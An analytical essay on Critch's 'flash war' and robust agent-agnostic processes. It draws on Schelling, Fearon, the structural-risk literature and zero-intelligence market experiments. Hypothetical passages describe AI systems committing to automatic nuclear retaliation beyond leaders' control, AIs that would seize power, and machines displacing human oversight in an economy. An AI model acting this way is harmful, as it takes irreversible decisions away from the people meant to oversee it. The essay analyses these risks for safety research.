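Critch wrote both versions to end the same way, and the officers in 1b do as they are told, which real officers sometimes don't. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false, and told his superiors so before he could be sure. If officers like Petrov catch half of the false alarms that a machine would have acted on, the war becomes about half as likely, so the outcome depends a good deal on who carries out the step.

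A defender of the concept could answer that a government relying on threats won't want officers like Petrov. An enemy who expects hesitation may be less afraid to attack, so the government has a reason to find more obedient officers or hand the decision to a machine. This would be a control loop, and it would gradually turn 1b into 1a. But the loop would maintain only the threat, and war itself comes only when a detector fails and nobody stops the response. In almost every year that doesn't happen, so whether deterrence "tends" to peace or to war depends on how many years one counts.

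### Honest machines that are too sure of themselves

The malfunction in Critch's story is not a failure of intent alignment, because a detector that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile has no aims of its own. Shulman had argued in the comments that catastrophes like Critch's are hard to construct without extreme misalignment. One commenter replied with a version of the flash war that capable AI systems start while loyally serving their governments.

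In this version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their leaders about them, and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide the systems are still their best chance. Neither side can tell how determined the other is, and the systems fight on until humanity is extinct or beyond recovery. At every step, the leaders and systems on each side think they are doing what is best for that side.

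Shulman doubted that anyone would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. If AI were powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction, he would expect it not to be awful at forecasting the risk. Bargaining between the two sides' systems might still fail, but the result shouldn't surprise their leaders much on average, because the systems would have given them calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it rates as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

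The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems outperform people in many areas and wrongly assume that they were better in this one too. Competitive pressure could lead them to skip the tests that would have revealed the mistake, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even leaders who could take back control might not want to once the war had begun, for fear of being at a disadvantage. If leaders could judge their systems accurately, that might be only because researchers had already done a lot of work on cooperation between AIs, such as building simulations of conflict to test the systems in.

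Even decades of peace would give leaders little evidence about whether an adviser was underestimating the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the true chance of war is 0.2% a year, and an overconfident adviser puts it at 0.02%. Fifty years of peace would have a 99% chance of happening if the adviser were right, and a 90% chance at the true figure. A weather forecaster can earn trust within months because it rains often, but nuclear war is too rare for an adviser to earn trust that way. Leaders would have to rely on simulations, near misses and the adviser's record on other subjects.

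Shulman's reply is more convincing about machines clever enough to advise a head of state than about the detectors in 1a, because automatic retaliation doesn't require a brilliant machine. Even an accurate forecast of the risk might not persuade governments to give up automatic retaliation. Suppose an adviser tells A's government that its automatic system adds 0.1% a year to the chance of war. If the government thinks that switching the system off would raise the chance of a deliberate attack by more than that, it will leave the system on, and B may reason in the same way. Both countries, and all the countries that had no say, are then exposed to false alarms from either system. Good advisers might propose a better arrangement, but the two governments would still have to agree to it.

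### Fear that feeds on itself

Game theorists worked on wars like this long before Critch. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual fear could drive two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. In one of his examples, an armed householder meets an armed burglar downstairs. Each may shoot only because he thinks the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

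The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He gives each country a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack together. Peace is best for both, but each may attack anyway, through madness or a mistake, with a probability both know. The table applies his formula to a country whose rival does not intend to attack.

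| Chance that each country attacks anyway | Payoff from trying to hold back | Payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In this model, each country does better to hold back below 50%, and each knows that the other can see this, so suspicion adds nothing to the original risk. Above 50%, both attack at once and war is certain. Schelling had instead expected suspicion to multiply the danger step by step.

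He found the multiplier by adding a warning system that makes mistakes. It can take an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and on a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A country that grows more afraid of attack will usually accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer planes. Those false alarms give its rival more to fear, and the rival does the same. Suppose each country's yearly chance of attacking by mistake is 0.05% plus half of the other country's chance. Both chances settle at 0.1%, twice what they would be without the feedback. If each country added nine tenths of the other's chance, they would settle at 0.5%, and if each added all of it, the risk would keep climbing.

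The two countries settle at an equilibrium that Schelling calls a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive. He also compares it to an externality, because a country that guards against false alarms makes its rival safer too but gives up some of its own protection against surprise. In his simplest case, where the countries are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, their best bargain is to have no warning systems.

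Such a bargain would be hard to enforce. Much depends on how long a country would wait to be sure, which no inspector can observe, and cheating might not be discovered until war had begun. Schelling therefore prefers steps that the other side can see, such as giving up some capacity for surprise attack or paying to improve the rival's warning system. In the 0.1% example, if A halves its own 0.05%, its chance of a mistaken attack falls to about 0.067%, and B's falls to about 0.083% even though B changes nothing. By the same arithmetic, A gains when B's system improves. Schelling compares the countries to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

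### Why rivals don't simply agree

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon addresses a different puzzle, which is why rational leaders go to war when war is costly and there should be some settlement both sides would prefer. He gives two main reasons they may not reach one. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, where one of them would gain by breaking a deal that nobody could enforce.

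His example of private information is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians just by saying its army was good, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. An AI that was intent-aligned with the Japanese government would have kept the same secrets. This fits the commenter's story, in which neither side's machines can tell how determined the other side is.

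To explain commitment problems, Fearon describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting repeatedly could help the two firms that were deciding whether to keep their reviewers, but it doesn't help the gunslingers, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

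Fearon also works out when the advantage of striking first makes a peaceful settlement impossible. Suppose A would win a war 70% of the time if it struck first and 30% if it struck second, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed value by fighting. A can expect a net 60% of that value from attacking, so it won't accept less in a settlement. The same is true of B, so it won't leave A more than 40%, and no division satisfies both. If each side would instead lose 30% by fighting, A would accept anything above 40% and B would concede up to 60%, so they could settle. In general, a settlement that neither side would break exists only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

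Everyone dies in Critch's story, which is worse than losing any dispute or the advantage of striking first, so two rational governments that understood this would never choose the flash war. Fearon's theory better explains why they leave the automatic systems running, since neither can prove how it has set its own or convincingly promise to wait. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, he argued, leaders didn't reason that one side would always want to attack, and they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He also noted the political scientist Robert Powell's objection to Schelling that reciprocal fear doesn't arise between rational adversaries. Schelling's first model is consistent with Powell's claim, and his second avoids the objection only because the warning systems make mistakes.

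*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

### Better detectors or a confirmation step

Suppose each of two countries has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year, that the alarms are independent, and that any alarm triggers automatic retaliation. The chance of a year with no false alarm is 0.999 × 0.999. Over 50 years, the chance of no false alarm is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of war.

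| Remedy | Chance of war over 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| A alone halves its detector errors | 7.2% |
| A alone eliminates its detector errors | 4.9% |
| Both countries halve their detector errors | 4.9% |
| A confirmation step between the governments stops nine alarms in ten | 1.0% |
| Both halve their errors and adopt the confirmation step | 0.5% |

Improving a detector is a single-agent fix. Even a perfect detector in A leaves a 4.9% risk of war, because B's false alarms can still start one. This illustrates Critch's point about fixing one system at a time. The confirmation step is a structural remedy because it changes the rules between the countries. But the table doesn't prove that structural remedies work better, since the two countries could also lower the risk to 1% without any agreement if each cut its detector errors by 90%.

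There is still reason to expect more from the confirmation step than from further engineering. When A's detector reports an attack from B, A has to infer whether B has launched anything, while B already knows. If the alarm is false, B badly wants A to know that. But B would falsely give the same assurance in a planned attack, so Schelling concludes that telling the truth will usually not be enough, and that each country needs a way to prove where its forces are. He suggests designing inspection systems to let the innocent establish their innocence, as well as to catch the guilty. For instance, inspectors already in place to monitor a ban on nuclear tests could be trained and equipped to help in a crisis.

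A false alarm can also lead to real military movements. Schelling quotes a scenario from Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in which meteors appear on Soviet radar and Soviet bombers set off towards the United States. American bombers take off as well. When the two fleets detect each other over the Arctic, this time accurately, each concludes that a real attack is under way. The governments would need to arrange, within a few hours at most, for both fleets to turn back in stages, with each able to check that the other was doing so.

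Waiting for confirmation is also dangerous if the attack is real. Suppose real attacks happen once in 10,000 years, false alarms once in 1,000, and the detector never misses an attack. Ten alarms in eleven are then false, which is a strong argument for waiting. But a government whose missiles would be destroyed on the ground may still feel that waiting is too risky. This is why Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, particularly emphasized forces that can survive an attack. A country that can retaliate tomorrow doesn't have to decide in the next ten minutes, and countries can often protect their forces without the enemy's agreement.

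Incentive analysis would therefore have found the confirmation step, and it mostly did, about sixty years before Critch's post. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, presents military cooperation with potential enemies as a way to improve a country's own military position. Critch's description draws attention to the relationship between the countries, which is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks that aligning each country's AI would be enough. But Schelling draws attention to it too, and he also explains what each country would gain by cheating and what it would need to observe.

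It also distinguishes cases that all fit the description "deterring threats with threats." Schelling considers the balance stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If it starts with 200, an attacker needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. In this simple model, equal forces are safer when both are larger, and an agreement to cut both could make a first strike more tempting. Someone who knew only that the countries were deterring threats with threats might well recommend the cut.

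Neither approach predicts when a war will start. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. The flash war is an extreme case, since the same two countries with the same machines could stay at peace for another fifty years or go to war immediately.

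## Attempts to define the concept through structural risk

Critch noted that other researchers might call the distrust behind the flash war a structural risk, which roughly means a risk that comes from the relations between actors rather than from one actor's malice or error. That term is two years older than his own, and more people have tried to define it. Critics who find Critch's concept vague might therefore find the definition they want in the work on structural risk.

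### What the 2021 post defines

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains one informal definition, based on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, but Critch advises readers not to use it. He would rather not treat a RAAP as an agent. For readers who want to, he defines a RAAP as an agent that runs on a set of "host" agents, has a boundary that cuts across theirs, and tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at the level of one host. The steel market's boundary, for instance, cuts across those of companies, since the market includes one company's sales department and another's purchasing department, but neither company's canteen.

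The boundary condition excludes very little, since almost any joint activity involves only part of what each participant does. The definition depends mostly on the requirement that the process continue to function, and Critch offers no measure of that. He doesn't say how large the interference may be, how long it may last or how often the process has to survive it. He also considers interference with only one host. An economy would still meet the definition if it might carry on as before when one company's AI became better aligned, yet change completely when every company's did. The definition therefore can't settle his dispute with Christiano about the production web.

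The definition doesn't require a control loop either. Critch writes that a robust process is "probably" robust because of a control loop of some kind. But a rope with fifty strands holds after one is cut, without any feedback, because the other forty-nine carry the load. Anyone trying to stop a process needs to know which kind of robustness it has. Each cut permanently weakens the rope, whereas distracting someone on the walk to the restaurant has no lasting effect, because she catches up.

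One of Critch's own examples, building tightly coupled systems, fits neither pattern. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularised the idea of such systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. Critch suggests that building one is itself a RAAP, because tight couplings often need further tight couplings to patch the problems they cause. This feedback drives the process further along rather than returning it to a previous course, so one would stop it quite differently from a process that corrects itself, as a thermostat does.

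A commenter proposed saying that the outcome is robust because the process is resilient, which usefully separates how often the same outcome occurs from how well the process recovers along the way. Another commenter asked for a study of a single RAAP that would describe its cause, the evidence that it exists and its effect on various threats. They also suggested candidates besides competition, including a general push towards goals that are easy to measure, and wondered whether these formed a web with many places to intervene rather than a single RAAP. Critch answered other parts of the comment but not this one.

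High-reliability organisations, which he mentions, are a promising subject for such a study. Social scientists have studied them for decades, and he thinks many beneficial agent-agnostic processes and control loops keep them running. Their staff change over time, so a researcher could check whether performance stays the same despite this and, if so, which procedures are responsible.

### Roles and particular agents

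Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, claimed that roles explain more than particular agents do. One can test this by moving agents between roles. Suppose a chain owns the only bakery in one town and a bakery with five rivals in another, and its two managers swap places after a year.

| Price of a loaf | Town with no rivals | Town with five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | £4.00 | £2.50 |
| **Manager B** | £3.80 | £2.30 |

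Changing the town moves the price by £1.50 and changing the manager moves it by 20p, so the role of sole seller explains more of the price than who fills it. This comparison gives Gilbert's gloss a clear meaning, though he didn't spell it out this way. It would be hard to run the same comparison on a whole civilisation.

Gilbert's gloss also fits poorly with Critch's stories. Gilbert is concerned with decisions that lead to path-dependent behaviour, in which early events shape what happens later. Critch stresses that the ending is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Both can be right only if early events affect how the ending comes about but not what it is.

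A reader suggested that a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, about the balance between state and society, might describe a RAAP. Gilbert agreed at first glance, and described the theory's subject as the way institutions tie different parts of society together on some principle. That description is broad enough to cover most constitutions. He added that the most likely path to multipolar failure is through particular forms of market failure, which might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. This claim is much more specific, but it is still an economic one.

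### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, when somebody misused the technology or a system behaved in an unintended way. People then think of ethical guidelines, better engineering and punishment as the remedies. But the causal chain is often much longer, and a technology can do harm by changing people's circumstances even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it.

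Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen the war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. They see a similar danger if AI helps one state to locate another's hidden missiles. The second state might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the resulting war need not involve any AI.

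They also ask how existing structures affect what people do with AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

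The structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Suppose 100 people ski across a slope, each with an independent 1% chance of setting off an avalanche. The chance that at least one does so is 63.4%, and it falls only to 63.0% if one skier stays at home. A gentler slope that cut each skier's chance to 0.1% would reduce the overall chance to 9.5%.

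With only three skiers on the steep slope, however, one person staying home cuts the risk by a third, from 3.0% to 2.0%. How much one agent matters depends on how many there are, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI.

The assumption is also about levels of risk, and it can give the wrong answer about a single event. An engineer who left the brake on would have saved that pedestrian, but might have done little to reduce the risk of such crashes in general if colleagues and competitors under the same pressure kept making the same trade-off. Someone who calls a harm structural needs to say whether they mean the single event or the general level of risk.

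Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend changing people's behaviour in a coordinated way, through regulation and legal liability within a country and through shared norms and institutions between countries. Coordination is harder between countries because no higher authority can enforce the rules. They quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Even so, they point out, rival states have reached agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Incentive analysis would also suggest these remedies. Critch complains that they give little attention to the control loops that make a RAAP likely to arise and persist.

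### Structure as incentives

Three years later, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) tried to clarify the term because people were using it to mean different things. They define structural factors as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do something harmful. On this view, "structural" is a way of looking at any risk rather than a kind of risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how important incentives are to a given danger and how much changing them would help compared with other measures.

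This definition is the clearest in the debate, and it largely supports the critics' position. If structure means incentives, a structural perspective is the same as incentive analysis. Clarke and Whittlestone also say in a footnote that their idea is essentially the same as Critch's, which would make his concept incentive analysis too.

The footnote belongs to their version of the avalanche analogy, which is about steep hiking trails and fits neither definition very well. A steep slope isn't an incentive, because it makes an avalanche more likely whatever the hikers want. Like the rope with fifty strands, it also doesn't recover from a disturbance as a RAAP does. If twenty of the hundred skiers stay at home, the chance of an avalanche falls to 55% and stays there. To get something like Critch's concept, one has to add a resort that sells the twenty empty places to other people, which brings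 the chance back up to 63%.

Other writers count more than incentives as structure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists seven factors that can make groups of AI agents dangerous, including selection pressures, network effects and a lack of trust, and describes them as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. For example, two agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate because each knows something the other doesn't. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the category of multi-agent risks covers those due to incentives "and/or" the structure of the system, which can cause cascading failures. One expert suspected that people would lose track of millions of autonomous agents producing patterns nobody intended.

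This is evidence that structure includes more than incentives, but weaker evidence that it includes more than economics covers. Game theorists have long studied what happens when people know different things, and Fearon's account of war depends on such differences. Cascading failures are a more promising case for the defenders, because a fault can spread through a network even when every member wants it to stop. Predicting how far it will spread requires knowing who is connected to whom, which a table of payoffs would not show. But engineers and economists already study such networks, and knowing that a failure can cascade isn't enough to predict whether it will happen again after a repair.

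*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* has two authors, one of whom later wrote in a comment under the post that its distinctions mostly introduce unnecessary or confusing abstraction. The commenter argued that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that the main thing is to take all of them into account. A harm could be called structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives, but the commenter thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

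Another commenter preferred the grades that lawyers use, which run from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. Lawyers can apply these grades to a single decision, which is an advantage over "structural". In the two-firm game, a firm that drops human review while knowing that it may wrongly deny loans is reckless. But the grade doesn't show whether a more careful firm in the same position would have survived, which is what Critch and proponents of the structural perspective want to know.

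### Harms that nobody pays for

David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the strongest case against dropping the abstraction. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently and without properly accounting for externalities, as he would with any such unregulated technology. He objected that "accident" makes this sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

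He recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, although they had said that it makes no sense to talk about the proportion of risk that is structural. His meaning is clear enough without the term. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, or $10 billion in expected damage. If the developer bears only 1% of any damage, it expects to lose $100 million and goes ahead. Suing it afterwards wouldn't help much, because no company could pay $100 trillion. Charging it in advance for the $9.9 billion that others expect to lose would stop the release.

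The unpriced harm Krueger describes is a standard externality and involves no process among many agents. A developer with no rivals would make the same decision, and changing that one developer would prevent the harm. This is less true of races between developers, which Krueger also has in mind, but his argument about unpriced harm doesn't depend on them. He gives a good reason for regulating AI and for distrusting the word "accident", but his argument doesn't make Critch's concept more precise.

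Many of the replies were about what "accident" means. People in aviation use the word for crashes they take very seriously, and the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. One reader thought "structural" sounded more forgiving than "accident", since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger answered that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

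A defender of the distinction gave a good example in his support on that point. The generals of two countries each want their AI to win a war, even if it kills people in the other country and some bystanders. Both AIs do as they are told, and between them they kill everyone. The defender agreed that this was neither an accident nor misuse by his own definitions, though he considered such cases marginal. Another commenter worried that solving alignment seems to deal with accidents but not with structural risk. The generals' war supports that worry better than the production web does, because its AIs obey their generals.

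### Google DeepMind's test

Shah and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, made structural risk one of four areas in Google DeepMind's safety plan, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. They grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs, and they warn that the areas overlap and leave some risks out. A harm counts as structural if nobody could have prevented it "by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

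This is the most testable wording so far, but it has a gap. Suppose two companies each build an AI that would seize power if it could, and the two systems are obstructing each other. Aligning one wouldn't prevent a disaster, because the other would remain. Read literally, the test could count the harm as structural, even though the remedy is to apply the same alignment research to both systems. Separating the two explanations requires asking what would happen if both systems were aligned.

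Later in the plan, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop slowly enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The generals' war meets the earlier test but doesn't fit this description, since the generals intend to kill people. Some of the examples fit this description but fail the earlier test. AI companions may distract people from more genuine pursuits, but a person can often avoid this by not using them. Society's values may become fixed because everyone relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, but if it really is one assistant, changing it might be enough.

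They doubt that a single technical solution exists for all or most structural risks. Each risk may need its own remedy, and people may have to decide politically what counts as a solution. Better alignment techniques would help indirectly, for example by letting regulators hold AI systems to requirements that are hard to state exactly. The plan cites Critch's post as one source for the worry that humanity could gradually lose control. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) applies the term "structural risk" still more broadly, to the ways AI transforms social, political and economic life.

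The main definitions classify even simple cases differently. Clarke and Whittlestone look at incentives, and Critch looks at recovery. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look at the effect of changing one agent, as does Google DeepMind's team.

| Case | Do incentives favour the harmful action? | Does the harm survive a change to one agent? | Does anything restore the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer ignores a risk to others | Yes | No | No |
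| A hundred skiers cross a steep slope | No | Almost entirely | No |
| A resort also resells any empty places | Yes, for the resort | Almost entirely | Yes |
| Two firms drop human review of loans | Yes | Yes, for the other firm's applicants | Yes, once an order to keep it lapses |

Only the last column describes what Critch wanted to add, and later writers on structural risk have developed that idea the least.

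### What a testable claim has to name

The charge of vagueness is fair to the concept as published, but a particular claim about a RAAP can escape it by naming four things:

1. The outcome, and how often or how soon it should occur.
2. The participants that one may replace, and what may replace them.
3. The disturbance, including its size and how long it lasts.
4. The feedback that corrects it, so that someone can remove the feedback and see whether the recovery stops.

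The restaurant walk can meet all of these. Suppose eight friends are a kilometre from the restaurant and walk 80 metres a minute, so they will arrive in 12.5 minutes. One stops to take a phone call and then follows at 100 metres a minute. Each minute on the phone puts her 80 metres behind, and she makes up 20 metres a minute, so she needs four minutes to recover from each minute of the call. She rejoins the others before they arrive if the call lasts no more than 2.5 minutes. That limit is a measure of robustness, and Critch's post does not include one.

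The feedback depends on her seeing the group and wanting to be with it. If she loses sight of her friends and doesn't know which restaurant they chose, the recovery should stop. Almost anyone can replace the leader if they know the way and want to eat there, but a leader who would rather go home may take everyone somewhere else. So even in Critch's clearest example, the process is agnostic only among people with certain knowledge and wishes. And if five of the eight stop together, the other three may well turn back to join them.

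For the production web, it helps to separate automation from extinction. A claim about automation might say that software will make most management decisions in some industry within ten years, whichever companies lead and whichever jobs they automate first. Any company could be replaced by another that seeks profit without changing the claim. The disturbance is that one company keeps its human managers for five years, and the feedback is that its customers leave for cheaper rivals. If it loses a fifth of its remaining customers each year, it will have about a third of them left after five years. If its customers stay, there is no feedback loop and the claim is wrong. Every part of this claim is familiar to economists, but the claim is specific.

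Extinction is much harder to specify. Critch accepted that the story needs misaligned machines as well as poor coordination, so the outcome depends on whether the machines do what their owners want, even if it doesn't depend on which companies take part. The story also lacks a feedback that would lead to extinction. Losing customers can explain why a company automates, but not why farmland that people still own and need would end up under factories. To extend the claim to extinction, Critch would have to explain what would turn the land over to factories even when a company or government decides to keep it for growing food.

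## Two economic studies of markets that behave alike whoever trades

Economists made claims of this kind long before Critch did. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be once the other travellers have run out of fuel, without knowing anything about the drivers. If the stations had been on a different road, different drivers would still be moving, and they would look just as far-sighted.

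Alchian argued that managers face too much uncertainty to work out which decision will earn the most, but that unprofitable firms close whatever their managers were thinking. The survivors, and the firms that copy them, can make an industry look as if somebody had calculated carefully. This is much the same competitive pressure that Critch describes, with bankruptcy as the feedback, and Alchian described it 71 years earlier.

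Gary Becker (1962), in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, made a similar argument about shoppers, based on their limited budgets. Suppose each shopper has £20 and divides it at random between apples, at £1 each, and everything else. On average they buy ten apples. If the price rises to £2, nobody can afford more than ten, and the average falls to five. Even if each shopper gets an extra £10, enough to keep buying ten apples and £10 of other things, the average is only 7.5. Shoppers on average buy less of something when its price rises, even though they choose at random. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, quotes Becker's conclusion that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational".

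Alchian, Becker and the economists who built on their work were not writing about RAAPs, so applying their results to Critch's dispute is an inference they did not make.

### Programs that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, published three decades after Becker's study, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a market with programs that named prices at random. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers bid and sellers make offers whenever they like, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an offer. Many stock exchanges work similarly.

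*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the set-up, in which each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Buyers had a private value for each unit they could buy, sellers had a private cost for each unit they could sell, and a trader's profit was the difference between that figure and the price. Some traders were graduate business students. The others were programs that drew a whole number between 1 and 200 each time and never learned. One kind of program could name any price it drew, while the other could not bid above its value or offer below its cost and so never traded at a loss.

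Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different values and costs. They measured efficiency as the traders' combined gains divided by the maximum possible.

| Market | Random programs | Random programs barred from losses | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

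When the random programs were barred from trading at a loss, they did about as well as the students, and better in market 5. Without that rule, they captured less than half of the possible gains in market 4. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

An example from Tubaro helps explain why. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The traders' total gain is largest, at 15, when the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 trade with the sellers at 1, 3 and 5. If all five units are traded, the total gain is only 5 however the traders pair up, because the values add up to 30 and the costs to 25.

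Programs that can't trade at a loss tend towards the larger figure. A buyer with a value of 10 can randomly bid any amount up to 10, so it usually outbids a buyer with a value of 4, and under the auction's rules only the highest bid counts. The buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs therefore tend to trade first. Once they have left, trading stops because the remaining buyers can pay no more than 4 and the remaining sellers can't accept less than 7.

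Mistakes also lower efficiency only a little, because the trades that go wrong are usually the ones that add least to the total. If the buyer with a value of 4 pushes out the one with a value of 6, the total falls from 15 to 13. If the trade between 6 and 5 never happens, it falls to 14.

When a trade goes through in this auction, all the other bids and offers lapse and everyone draws again. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, a replication of the study, shows that the results depend crucially on this rule, which earlier readers had overlooked. Gode and Sunder later changed the rules one at a time. According to Ladley, they found that collecting all the bids and offers before matching them raised efficiency further, although the market took longer to reach a price.

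Both sides of Critch's dispute can use this study. Critics can say that economists already had a working example of an agent-agnostic process in 1993, with the rules, the outcome and the replacements all specified. Defenders can answer that incentives don't explain the outcome. The programs don't want anything, so a table of their payoffs from each action wouldn't predict what they do, whereas the rules of the auction predict their combined gains quite well. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) uses the double auction to make the same distinction between structure and strategy, and judges structure more important there.

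### Is the ban on losses a rule?

This reading depends on the ban on losses being one of the market's rules. Gode and Sunder called it "market discipline", since a trader who can't pay can't settle an account. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but it can't observe how much the goods are worth to her. To stop her from overpaying, it would have to find out that value and confiscate any cash she had beyond it. Someone who goes out with £50 to buy a book worth £20 to her could pay £30 for it. She refuses because she would rather keep the money, so an incentive prevents the loss rather than a market rule.

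Tubaro similarly argues that the programs have more than zero intelligence, because they accept only trades that leave them no worse off, though they don't look for the best one. The objection seems right. It limits the interchangeable traders to those who turn down losing trades, but that still includes nearly everyone, from careless beginners to professionals.

Who is trading affects prices more than it affects efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among programs that trade at random can be well away from equilibrium, by a predictable amount. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between human sellers would push the price down towards 50. The programs never sell below 50 and often sell above it, so their average price must be above 50. *Adaptive-Aggressive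 Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) notes that earlier experimenters had tried markets like this with people, but Gode and Sunder had not tried them with their programs.

Cliff and Bruten then gave their own programs a simple form of learning, and the results came much closer to the human data. According to *Time Matters* (2021), these programs behave like people in all the market arrangements, symmetric or not, that the economist Vernon Smith used in his original experiments.

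Gjerstad and Shachat go further and argue that prices among the random programs don't converge at all. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs with some simple learning. The range of the random programs' prices tends to narrow during a period because the traders with the most room to bargain leave first, but it widens again when the next period begins.

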